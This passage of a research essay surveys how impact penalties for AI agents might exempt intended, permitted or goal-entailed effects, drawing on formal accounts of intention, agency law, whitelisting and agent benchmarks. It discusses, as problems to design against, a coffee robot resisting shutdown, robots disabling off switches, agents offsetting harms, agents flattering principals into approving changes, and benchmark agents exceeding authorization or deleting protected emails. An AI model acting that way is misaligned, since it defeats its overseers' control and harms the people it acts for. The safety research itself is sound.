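In addition, Y must be subset-minimal, which means that no smaller set taken from Y passes the same test.

### Why the set has to be minimal

Without this last condition, Bob would count as intending the loss of Alice's car. If both the payout and the loss are guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 100, so the pair passes the test, as would the payout paired with anything else. But the payout passes by itself, so the pair is not minimal, and Bob does not count as intending the loss.

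The definition uses sets because agents can have several reasons for one act. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him, so if he expects to get away with it, planting the bomb is worth 100. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 50, and Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. He would also plant it to kill Rufus if Sibella were going to die anyway. He loses his reason to act only if both deaths are guaranteed, so the minimal set contains both and he intends both.

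An agent can also welcome an effect without intending it. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice and would get 5 points of pleasure from the loss of her car. Burning the garage is now worth 95 to him, but if the payout were guaranteed, he would get 100 by doing nothing, so the loss is still a side effect. If the pleasure is worth 15, burning the garage is worth 105. Bob would then light the fire even if the payout were guaranteed, and he intends both the payout and the loss.

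### Choosing the alternative

The test's result depends on which alternative actions it includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call these the reference set and let the modeler choose it. They describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. The money adds 5 to his utility, impressing his girlfriend adds 3, pleasing his parents adds 2, and working subtracts 1, so the job he takes has a utility of 7.

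Suppose his alternative is not to work. That option would be worth 5 if the money were guaranteed, 3 if his girlfriend's admiration were guaranteed, and 8 if both were, so he intends both. If his alternative is the other job, guaranteeing the admiration is enough to make that job worth 9. He then intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have had the money either way.

The reference set therefore works like the baseline in an impact penalty. It often contains doing nothing, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner sometimes also include what society regards as the moral choice. In one of their examples, someone saves one person instead of two because saving two would ruin his new shoes. He counts as intending to spare his shoes only if the reference set includes saving two. A designer who follows this approach needs some norms as well as a causal model.

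### From variables to outcomes

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore added two conditions for intending a particular outcome. The outcome must be a possible result of the action, and no other possible outcome can be better for the agent.

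Ward and colleagues found two faults in this addition, which they illustrate with a program that recommends videos and earns utility when the user watches. The program does best if the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot cause this. Under the 2018 definition, the program still intends this outcome. The definition also implies that the program does not intend its recommendation to make the user watch, although it chose the recommendation for that reason.

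The second fault would do more damage in an impact penalty. An outcome the agent can't influence is the same under an inaction baseline, so the agent loses no points whether or not the penalty exempts that outcome. But suppose a drug has a small chance of curing a patient completely and a good chance of giving them ten years of remission. The agent would intend only the complete cure, so a penalty that exempted intended outcomes would take off points for every patient in remission. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner saw part of this problem. They thought that "hopes" might be a better word than "intends" when the result is uncertain, and that any reasonably good result might then count.

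Ward and colleagues solved it by guaranteeing outcomes only in some settings, where a setting is one way that all the chance events in the model could turn out. They also replaced single actions with policies, which are rules for choosing actions. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if, for some alternative policy π′,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′; Y as under π in settings W]

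Here U is the agent's utility, E is its expected value, Y contains the variable in question and W contains the setting. Each variable in Y can have its own W, and both Y and the sets of settings must be minimal. Minimality excludes any setting where the outcome would be the same under either policy, because guaranteeing the outcome there makes no difference. The recommender therefore intends the user to watch when its choice makes the user watch, but not when the user has fallen asleep.

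Ward and colleagues proved that under this definition, an agent's decision is always an actual cause of whatever the agent intentionally causes, at least in the agent's own model of the world. They use an old philosophical example to explain why the model must be the agent's own. A man driving to his uncle's house to kill him gets nervous, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to kill anyone by losing control of the car.

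### The path from decision to utility

A causal model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables that directly depend on it. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. If Bob does not care about Alice's car, no arrow leads from the car to his utility, so he cannot intend its loss, however large the payout is.

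The converse holds only in a weaker form. For any graph with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some equations and probabilities but may not under others. For example, when Bob feels sorry for Alice, an arrow leads from the car to his utility, but the loss is still a side effect.

These are also the conditions for an instrumental control incentive, a formal version of an instrumental goal that Tom Everitt and colleagues defined in 2021. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. An agent has this incentive if it could gain by controlling a variable, but what it intends depends on why it chose its policy.

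The path criterion could save a lot of computation, because a program could first discard every variable that does not lie on a path to the agent's utility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suspected that finding intended outcomes is intractable in general but manageable if the sets of variables are limited in size. Even then, a model with a million variables, as Armstrong and Levinstein imagined, has about 170 quadrillion sets of three.

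### Ashton's requirements for algorithms

Ashton drew on the law to list twelve requirements for a definition of intent that courts could apply to algorithms. For example, the agent must have had a choice and must have foreseen the result by its own estimate, but the result need not have been likely and the agent need not have succeeded. An agent that intends an end also intends the steps the end requires, and it intends a future result only if it has committed to the actions that would cause it.

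Ashton then defined an agent as directly intending a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and has the result as its aim. The last condition holds if the agent wants the result or could have done something that it thought less likely to produce it. Bob could have left the garage alone, which would have been less likely to destroy Alice's car, so on a literal reading he directly intends to destroy the car. A penalty that exempted every directly intended result would therefore exempt every side effect the agent foresaw and could have made less likely.

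Ashton defended the broad version because it reflects what courts do. Someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can hardly deny intending harm. The broad version makes sense for a court, which uses intent to hold people responsible, but that same breadth makes it unsuitable for an exemption.

Ashton also required virtually certain side effects to count as obliquely intended. Ward and colleagues left this out, and so did Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, added it to the 2018 definition. An agent that does a in order to bring about some intended outcome obliquely intends a side effect s if, for a threshold C close to 1,

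P(s | a) > C or P(s | a and the intended outcome) > C

The second condition covers the unreliable bomb on the aircraft, because the passengers' deaths are certain if the bomb explodes and the insurer pays. Neither probability depends on how much the bomber values anything, so this condition is easier to calculate than the guarantee test.

Ashton also noticed that the guarantee test needs values for impossible situations, such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded. The table for Bob's fire assumed that he values the money however he gets it. If the modeler had instead given the money a value only when it follows a fire, guaranteeing the payout would make doing nothing worth 0. Bob would then no longer intend the payout on its own, and the test would have to guarantee the fire as well.

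### A procedure for finding side effects

Ashton made the most direct attempt to separate intended consequences from side effects in 2022. Ashton began with medicine, where a side effect is a reaction to a drug other than the intended therapeutic effect. He concluded that nobody can identify an algorithm's side effects without knowing its purpose and mapping the causal mechanisms involved. His method has four steps:

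1. Find the outcomes that the agent's policy intends.
2. Add every intermediate outcome that those outcomes require. Ashton calls this the "omelette requirement".
3. Class everything else that causally depends on the policy as a side effect.
4. Grade the agent's culpability for each harmful side effect.

In Bob's case, step 1 covers the payout, step 2 the burning of the garage and step 3 the loss of Alice's car. For step 4, Ashton uses the states of mind in the *Model Penal Code*, so Bob's culpability for the car depends on what he foresaw or should have foreseen. If the insurer refuses to pay, an intended outcome has failed to occur, which Ashton suggests calling an adverse outcome rather than a side effect.

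The procedure has no separate class for goal-entailed effects. When a robot paints cars pink, their owners' surprise is neither intended nor required for the cars to be pink, so step 3 classifies it as a side effect, along with the overspray on a neighbour's hedge. But Ashton also noted that a side effect may fail to occur even when the agent achieves its goal, which is true of the overspray but hardly of the surprise.

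Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a number in place of Ashton's grades. For an action a that leads to a harm and an alternative b that makes the harm less likely, the degree of blame is

[P(harm | a) − P(harm | b)] × (N − extra cost of b) / N

If b costs no more than a, the extra cost is zero. The larger N is, the less a given extra cost reduces the agent's blame. The agent's overall degree of blame is the highest value for any alternative. Suppose N is 20 and the robot breaks a vase because going around it would take two more seconds. The detour would have prevented the harm for certain at an extra cost of 2, so the degree of blame is 1 × 18/20 = 0.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would let a court or designer use the probabilities that the agent ought to have had, as under the objective standard in negligence law.

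A designer could multiply the penalty for each side effect by its degree of blame, but this would double-count the reward lost by avoiding harm. The robot already loses two points of task reward when it takes the detour.

### Double effect in logic programs

Other researchers have encoded the doctrine of double effect in logic programs, which draw conclusions from facts and rules. In an early example by Pereira and Saptawijaya, the programmers labelled each killing as intentional or unintentional by hand. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, objected that this left the moral reasoning to the programmer, and used a causal rule instead. Their program forbids an action if its bad effect leads to a good one, because they equate using an event as a means with intending it. The program permits diverting a train away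 from five people and towards one, but forbids pushing someone in front of the train to stop it. Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts*, built on this work with a formal version of the NESS test, which lets their system handle harms with more causes than were needed.

Berreby and colleagues' rule doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so it can count an event as a means even when the agent didn't intend it as one. Suppose a surgeon operates to save a patient, but the patient dies and the patient's organs then save someone else. The rule would forbid the operation because a bad event leads to a good one, even though the surgeon wasn't trying to obtain the organs. The program also needs a list of rights to tell good events from bad ones, which the designer of an impact penalty hoped to avoid.

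### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes agreement on a formal definition of intention as an open problem, and notes that a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a definition of intention from the legal philosopher Antony Duff to agents that learn by trial and error without building a model of the world. Under Duff's definition, someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. An agent's reward could plausibly stand in for wanting, but the paper notes that talk of belief may be a stretch. It also quotes a simpler test, under which an effect is intended if the agent would consider the action a failure without it. Bob would consider his fire a failure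 if the insurer refused to pay, but not if Alice's car survived.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to the design of a system, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026), which also cites Ward and colleagues, is about measuring what it calls functional intentionality in order to hold AI systems accountable.

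Logics of intention tend to imply that agents intend too many of the consequences of what they intend. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) addresses this problem, and argues that an agent can intend one thing without intending another that it knows to be equivalent. For example, a robot might know that the cars will be pink if and only if their owners are surprised, and still intend only the colour.

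### A penalty that exempts intended outcomes

Ward and colleagues do not propose an impact penalty, but a designer could build one on their definition by leaving intended outcomes out of the distance:

reward = task reward − λ × distance over unintended outcomes

Suppose a robot takes Bob's place, and its task reward assigns the same values to outcomes as he did. It also loses λ points if the fire destroys Alice's car, but none for the payout or the burned garage. If the robot can save the car by soaking the wall first, and loses 3 points for doing so, it will soak the wall whenever λ is above 3. The penalty therefore protects the car without discouraging the arson.

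The guarantee test should use the task reward alone as the agent's utility. If it used the full reward, which includes the penalty, every variable that the penalty counts would have an arrow leading to utility. An agent that offsets a cancer cure by killing other people would then count as intending the killings, since they reduce its penalty. With the task reward alone, no path leads from the killings to utility, so they are side effects and the agent loses points for them.

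Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the alternatives in the reference set. A robot that goes around a vase earns a task reward of 4, whereas the straight path would have earned it 6. If the reference set includes the straight path, that alternative already earns more without guaranteeing any outcome. The minimal set is then empty, and the robot intends nothing, not even to arrive. If the only alternative is to stay put, which earns 0, guaranteeing the robot's arrival raises that reward to 10, so the robot intends to arrive. The designer should therefore use the same inaction baseline in the guarantee test as in the penalty.

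### The coffee robot

Even with these choices, the penalty would exempt something most designers would want penalized. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, has to get beans, operate an espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. To use invented numbers, suppose the coffee is worth 10 and each of these steps subtracts 1, so the whole plan is worth 7.

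Doing nothing is worth 0, even if one or two of the steps are guaranteed, because getting coffee requires all three. If all three are guaranteed, the robot gets its coffee without acting, so doing nothing is worth 10. The minimal set therefore contains all three steps, and the robot intends each of them. Ward and colleagues regard this as a strength of their definition, since a definition of intention should cover instrumental goals.

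If this definition were used to exempt intended outcomes from a penalty, however, the robot would not be penalized for resisting shutdown. The same problem arose when the painting robot disabled its off switch. Raising λ would not help, because λ applies only to unintended outcomes. The problem is also not limited to the coffee example. A robot can't finish its work once someone has switched it off, so almost every task has a causal path from the robot's decision, through whether it stays on, to its task reward. Whenever someone is likely to switch the robot off early and the robot can easily prevent it, the robot will probably intend to do so.

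The guarantee test can't separate using up the beans from resisting shutdown, because the coffee depends on both. A designer could instead change what the robot gains from resisting. Ward and colleagues mention path-specific objectives, which reward an agent only for effects produced along approved paths in the causal graph. If the robot got no reward for coffee it could make only by resisting shutdown, it would have no reason to resist. But someone would have to tell the robot that it may use the espresso machine and may not interfere with its off switch.

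## The view that permission draws the line

An AI can use up coffee beans and resist shutdown as steps towards making a cup of coffee, but the person who wants the coffee accepts only the first. According to the fourth position, an impact penalty should exempt the effects that the principal, the person the AI acts for, has permitted or would permit if asked, and penalize the rest.

A single weight λ then works for both the kitchen robot and the painting robot, which no single penalty on means could do. The kitchen robot's principal accepts the loss of the eggs, so the robot is not penalized for breaking them. The painting robot's principal does not accept the loss of the off switch, so any λ above the 5 points at stake stops the robot from disabling it.

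The designer cannot keep the penalty value-free but does not need a full account of human values. Someone who cannot explain what makes a life go well can still tell a robot whether it may break her eggs. She could write these permissions down in advance, or the robot could ask for them or learn them from her reactions.

### Whitelisting permitted changes

Alexander Turner proposed the simplest written form, a whitelist, in a post on his website, TurnTrout. The list names a few permitted changes, and the agent loses points for all others. In the version Turner tested, the agent picks out the objects around it and assigns probabilities to what each one is. Suppose it thinks an object is a vase with probability 0.8 and a heap of shards with probability 0.2. If its action changes these to 0.1 and 0.9, then 0.7 of the probability has moved from "vase" to "shards", and the agent loses points in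 proportion to that shift unless the whitelist permits the change. People build the list by showing the agent examples of acceptable changes. Each entry works in one direction only, so an entry that lets the agent mend a vase doesn't let it break one.

Turner compared two agents in 100 random gridworlds, rewarding both only for reaching a goal square quickly. The agent without a whitelist broke more than 80 objects. The agent with a whitelist finished every gridworld without breaking anything when sensor noise was reasonable, and failed up to 10 of them when noise was highest.

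A list of object types is crude, so Turner also described a version that treats each object as a point in a learned space, where similar objects lie close together. When an object changes from z₁ to z₂, the penalty is the smallest value, over all whitelisted changes from a to b, of

distance(z₁, a) + distance(z₂, b)

Permission to turn a grey car pink would then nearly cover turning a grey van pink.

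Whitelisting compares each object with what it was before, so it has the same strength and weakness as the starting-state baseline. The agent has no reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt, but it has a reason to stop changes that people make. Turner calls such an agent "clingy". One remedy he mentions is a quota, under which the agent loses points only if a change happens more often than it would have without the agent. The quota weakens the protection in the cancer case. If N people would have died of cancer, the quota allows N deaths, so an agent that cures them all could cause N other deaths without losing a point. The penalty would give it no reason to cause those deaths, but wouldn't deter it if they helped with its task.

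Turner argued that a gap in the whitelist leads to missed opportunities rather than unsafe behaviour, since the agent avoids whatever the list leaves out. This holds only for changes that alter how the agent classifies things. A strong magnet can wipe a hard drive, but the agent still classifies it as a hard drive and so receives no penalty. An agent without permission to turn a floor into loose tiles might come to see the floor as a collection of tiles, and could then pull it up without penalty. Turner acknowledged both problems. They matter because a more capable agent is likely to find new ways to describe the world and to cause new kinds of effect.

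### Asking and learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky's fallback, described on Arbital, uses an impact measure to decide which effects the AI should ask its operators about. Before it acts, the AI sorts the effects of its plan by size and shows them the largest. The measure must include every effect that people would consider large, but it does not have to separate good effects from bad ones. Operators reviewing a cancer cure could approve the healthier patients and the larger population, and reject a plan that also kills people to keep the death rate steady. The AI could then minimize everything they had not approved. But the measure must rank effects roughly as the operators would. If it tracks air molecules, for example, changes in the weather will fill the top of the list.

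Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that saves people's time by having the agent ask questions only when it has to. The agent first looks for a way to finish the task without changing any feature it is unsure about. If it can't find one, it asks a person about a few of those features, chosen to limit the reward it could miss by asking about the wrong ones, and then plans again. A robot with a clear path around a vase would never ask about the vase. If boxes blocked the path, it might ask whether it could move them. A later version stops work if every possible plan has an unacceptable side effect.

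In another method that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, the agent begins with no knowledge of its side effects and learns a penalty from people's feedback. The task takes priority, but the designer sets a slack, the amount of task reward the agent may give up to avoid side effects. The robot that earns 6 by breaking a vase and 4 by walking around it will spare the vase if the slack is 2, but will break it if the slack is 1, however much people mind. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable where safety is critical.

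Feedback takes a lot of work to collect and may be late or biased, and people may not describe the world in the same terms as the agent. The agent may detect that it has scratched a wall without registering that anyone minds.

### Implied authority

Agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, lets them do some things without asking, through implied authority. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and to perform "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares actual authority to a specification in computer science, but in agency law, the specification is expected to be incomplete.

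In Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), someone who has to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, and an agent who has to buy first-edition gaming books may sign a purchase contract. But if the seller bullied the buyer at school, the agent may not accept a clause that gives up the buyer's right to a trial over the bullying. What an agent may do also depends on the circumstances. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), an agent who chose the most expensive courier service probably had implied authority to do so, because the delivery was urgent and the principal had given no direction about the choice.

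The coffee robot would have implied authority to use the beans and the espresso machine, but not to resist shutdown. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agents must follow the principal's lawful instructions, and their authority ends when they learn that the principal has revoked it or should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A principal who reaches for the off switch has withdrawn her permission to go on making coffee, so the robot can't justify resisting as a step towards making it.

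Implied authority resembles the class of goal-entailed effects, since both cover things nobody mentioned and depend on what is normal. But authority applies to what the agent does, while goal-entailed effects are consequences of success. An auctioneer has implied authority to accept bids, whereas the seller's empty shelves are a consequence of the sale. An agent can also have authority for an effect that isn't goal-entailed. The expensive courier was within the agent's authority, although cheaper services would also have delivered the package. Conversely, if every road has puddles, splashing pedestrians is goal-entailed but may not be authorized, since a principal who knew about it might prefer to cancel the trip.

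Under the law, doubtful cases depend on what a reasonable person in the agent's position would infer that the principal wants. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) predicts that AI agents will need the same kind of interpretation, because their instructions will also be incomplete. A designer who adopts this standard has to give the agent a good model of what people normally want, and such a model is a large part of what the impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

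### How often agents exceed their permission

SABENCH, the benchmark that *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced in October, tests whether agents built on language models stay within what a user has authorized. It contains 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The researchers call any change an agent makes to these records a write. For each task, they list the writes that the user's request authorizes. They define collateral damage as

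writes made − (writes explicitly authorized + writes implicitly authorized)

where the minus sign removes every authorized write from the set of writes the agent made. The implicit part is much narrower than implied authority in law. It only lets an agent mark a message as read if the agent also does something else with that message, such as replying to it.

In one task, the user wants the agent to reply to a client's complaint about a software fault. The records also include an internal ticket about the same fault. Four of the 11 models sent the reply and then added a comment to the ticket. The benchmark measures whether agents exceed their permission rather than whether they do harm, so it counts this as collateral damage even if the comment helped.

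Each model attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs.

| Runs | Share with collateral damage |
|---|---|
| All runs | 15.2% |
| Ambiguous requests | 38.8% |
| All other requests | 8.4% |
| Runs that met the goal | 12.8% |
| Runs that met the goal, without ambiguous requests | 4.1% |

An ambiguous request might ask the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan when Alice has sent two with the same subject. The researchers had told every model to ask in such cases, so any write before a question counts as a violation. These tasks have no goal to check, so every run on them automatically counts as meeting the goal. They account for 192 of the 252 runs that met the goal and caused collateral damage. The 4.1% figure therefore better shows how often an agent completes a clear task but also does something unauthorized.

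Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they caused collateral damage. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 caused collateral damage in 7.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.5%, though it also asked unnecessary questions most often, in 17.3% of runs on clear requests. Developers have since released newer models that these results don't cover.

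The rates also depend on where the researchers drew the boundary. If permission to change a record in one way counts as permission to change it in any way, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 13.3%. If only writes visible to outsiders count, it falls to 7.6%. Three people judged 106 of the writes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. On 28, there was no majority for "authorized" or "not authorized". On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times. People therefore share a fairly clear sense of permission in most of these cases, but about a quarter of the cases have no agreed answer for an agent to learn.

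The researchers told three models to stop and ask before writing to anyone outside the workspace or changing anything the user had not named. On 115 of the harder tasks, this cut the share of runs with collateral damage by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the share that met the goal by 13 to 17 percentage points.

In VeriHarm-Bench, published in November 2026, Chen and colleagues wrote a test for one particular unrequested harm in each coding task, rather than listing what the agent may change. The agents completed the task and caused that harm in 58.2% of runs, ranging from 50.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol to 72.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which weaker agents had already caused the harm, so these figures are not comparable with SABENCH's. The figures show that stronger agents often make the same mistakes, but not how common the mistakes are in ordinary work. Each test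 also misses any harm other than the one it was written for.

Restricting an agent's tools does not remove the problem, because a command that can send an email can also send it to the wrong person. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) ran models in a framework that allowed only six shell commands without special approval. The five best models still had unsafe action rates between 7% and 23%, for actions such as forwarding confidential data or deleting protected emails.

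Developers also write general rules for their models. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). It also recommends controlling side effects to limit the damage from mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Like implied authority, this guidance gives the agent discretion and relies on its judgment about the limits. The SABENCH results on ambiguous requests show that telling a model to ask does not guarantee that it will recognize when it needs to.

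### People other than the principal

A principal can permit the loss of her own eggs but not her neighbour's. The law recognizes this limit by holding employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, so doing a job does not excuse harming outsiders.

Agents also have to recognize whose permission counts. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested 16 models, including some, such as Claude Fable 5.1, that are newer than those in SABENCH. In one task, a user wants to change a password to one he has chosen, and an acquaintance emails to suggest a different one. Only the user has the right to make that change. When the researchers added messages like this, the strongest group of models failed 55% of the tasks they had previously passed.

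*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) says a plan has a side effect on someone if that person could have reached a goal before the plan but can't afterwards. The planner gives each such goal a weight, which can be the probability that someone will pursue it next, and looks for the plan that minimizes the total weight of the goals it blocks. Measures that protect the agent's own options can miss these effects. For example, if a tall robot puts a tool on a high shelf, the robot can still reach it but shorter people can't.

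Klassen and colleagues' main example is a robot truck that leaves oil on every square it crosses on its way to a factory. Animals cannot cross the oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and if it chooses them well, it blocks only one goal. When they instead set the planner to change as few facts as possible, the number of changes fell from 17 to 13, but the plan still blocked all three goals. The plan that protected the animals' goals took 38 seconds to compute, rather than half a second.

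The definition does well on several of the earlier examples. Replicating paint that eats bystanders stops them from achieving any of their goals, while car owners who notice a new colour lose few or none. A robot that disables its off switch blocks the principal's goal of stopping it. But someone has to list the goals and set their weights. A cancer cure may block a hospital owner's goal of earning as much as last year, and nothing in the definition gives that goal a low weight. Klassen and colleagues also warn that a robot could disrupt goals outside the list to protect those on it. Their planner considers only the next goal someone pursues, not a longer sequence.

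### Influence over what is permitted

An agent that gains from permission has a reason to influence the person who gives it. Suppose a plan scores 10 with a certain change and 4 without it. If an honest description of the change is approved half the time and a flattering one 90% of the time, the agent averages 7 with the honest description and 9.4 with the flattering one. Arbital raises the same concern about an AI that could steer its programmers into approving consequences by mistake.

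Turner suggested making the agent indifferent to whether people approve its requests. If the agent gets 10 points whether people approve or refuse, it gains by requesting changes that it knows they will refuse, but if it gets 4 points either way, it has no reason to ask. A designer can avoid both problems by setting a fixed rule for when the agent asks, as Zhang, Durfee and Singh did, and scoring both answers equally. The agent then has no incentive to describe a change either flatteringly or accurately.

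Agency law deals with influence by attaching conditions to consent. A principal can excuse conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, but only if the agent acted in good faith and disclosed the important facts, including those it should have known, so that it can't benefit from its own ignorance. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act the principal could reasonably expect. A designer could apply the same rule to an impact penalty, so that permission wouldn't count if the agent obtained it by leaving out an important fact. To enforce this, the designer would need to know what the agent had foreseen.

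### Permission for distant consequences

Permission works best for acts that a principal can recognize when she grants it. SABENCH can list the emails an agent may send, but it does not track what the recipients do next. A principal who lets an agent spray the replicating paint without knowing that it replicates has authorized the spraying but not the paint's later effects. A disclosure rule would cancel her permission if the agent knew or should have known about those effects.

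Harmless consequences are harder to deal with. A cancer cure affects pensions, house prices, school places and many other things that no principal would think to mention. If the penalty exempts only what she has specifically approved, the agent loses points for all of these effects and has a reason to offset them. Approving everything that follows from the cure would exempt too much, as the replicating paint showed. Showing her only the largest effects would shorten the list, but she would still have to judge each one. The many small effects left unseen could together give the agent a strong reason to offset them.

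## Consequences that follow from achieving the goal

If a woman asks an agent to paint her car pink, she will notice the new color and be surprised, whether the agent uses a brush, a roller or a spray gun. The four positions first differ over this kind of effect. A plain penalty, legal causation and tests of intention all count her surprise against the agent. Permission exempts it only if somebody remembers to mention it, which she is unlikely to do. Under the legal test, a program could confirm that the paint caused her surprise. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing accidents that involve several AI agents, proves that one computable test of causation finds exactly the NESS causes in models where adding an event never prevents the outcome.

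An agent penalized for such an effect has a reason to offset it, for example by blurring the owner's vision. Arbital adds that an agent might carry out its task in a way that makes success less likely to have the intended consequences.

One reply is that a better distance measure would make these effects too small to matter. According to *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the attainable-utility measure assigns a low impact to painting cars pink and a high impact to tiling the universe with pink cars, because the agent could do little else afterwards. This may be good enough when the effect is as small as surprising a few car owners. But some goal-entailed effects grow with the success of the task. If a cure saves more people, the population rises more, and most measures penalize the agent more.

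Three repairs try to exempt these effects by formula.

### Exempting effects that run through the goal variable

A variable mediates an action's effect on an outcome when the action changes the outcome by changing that variable. When a painter paints a car, the car's colour mediates the effect on what the owner sees, but not the headache she gets from the fumes, because grey paint would also have caused it.

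The mediation rule exempts effects that run only through the goal variable, G. It compares the agent's plan, a, with a world in which the agent does nothing but an intervention gives G the value it would have had under a:

impact(a) = distance(world under a, world under inaction with G as under a)

In this baseline, the car turns pink without anyone painting it. The owner notices in both worlds, so her surprise adds nothing to the distance. Her headache does add to it, because it occurs only in the world where the agent painted the car.

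The cancer case shows how this affects offsetting. Suppose 1,000 people die each year if the agent does nothing, a cure would save 100 of them, and the penalty counts total deaths.

| Plan | Deaths | Distance from inaction (1,000 deaths) | Distance from inaction with cancer cured (900 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure cancer | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Cure cancer and kill 100 other people | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

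Under the plain inaction baseline, the agent gains 100λ by killing. Under the mediation rule, it loses 100λ.

Unlike Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison with owners who got rich by luck, this rule also covers successes that luck could not produce, because the modeler sets the variable directly. However, the modeler has to work out what the world would be like if cancer vanished without treatment.

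Lindner and colleagues suggested something close to the mediation rule. They would use a causal graph to identify a task's consequences as the children of the goal state, meaning the variables that an arrow from it reaches directly. Their baseline would keep the agent from interfering with those variables and let it offset everything else. Protecting only the children would not be enough in the cancer case, because a cure affects patients' survival directly but affects population size only through their survival. The protection has to extend to everything further down the graph. Lindner and colleagues left open how to treat tasks that have no goal state and in which the agent earns reward bit by bit.

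The mediation rule handles both standard offsetting examples, which none of the earlier baselines could do. Once the agent has lifted the vase off the conveyor belt, the vase is also off the belt in the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. For the shopping trip, the baseline is a house where the groceries arrived without anyone opening the door. If the wind blows in through the open door and breaks a vase, the penalty includes the broken vase, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

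Paint that copies itself also counts as high impact, provided that the designer names the colour of the cars, not the coat of paint, as the goal variable, because the cars being pink does not cause the paint to replicate.

The rule fails in the nuclear plant example. Suppose the plant's cooling pumps run on electricity from its own reactor. Shutting down the reactor stops the pumps, the fuel overheats and radioactivity escapes. The release happens entirely through the goal variable, so it also happens in the baseline, and an agent that lets it happen loses no points. The rule counts a release only if it happens some other way, for example because the agent cut a pipe. An agent that brings in a diesel generator to keep the pumps running loses points, because it prevents something that happens in the baseline. Lindner and colleagues' version has the same fault if it protects everything downstream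 of the goal.

The rule also doesn't exempt the means of achieving the goal. When the goal is an omelette, the baseline contains both the omelette and three unbroken eggs, so the kitchen robot still loses 3λ for breaking them.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, cut causal paths for a different purpose. They wanted to stop agents from using certain parts of the world as a means, such as people's political beliefs. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Their method does not reward or punish changes to it, but removes the agent's reason to make them. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

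E[U under a; Z as under ā]

where U is the agent's utility, Z is the delicate part of the world and ā is a default action. The agent gets credit for what its action would achieve if Z developed as it would have by default.

In one experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it values the short path as if the person were still in the way. Valued like this, the short path earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

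The other experiment used a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever they see, so the system can win more clicks by making their tastes more predictable. Path-specific training slowed the change in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, so removing an agent's reason to cause an effect doesn't prevent the effect. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that agents are unlikely to harm it unless they have a reason to. They call proving stability an open challenge.

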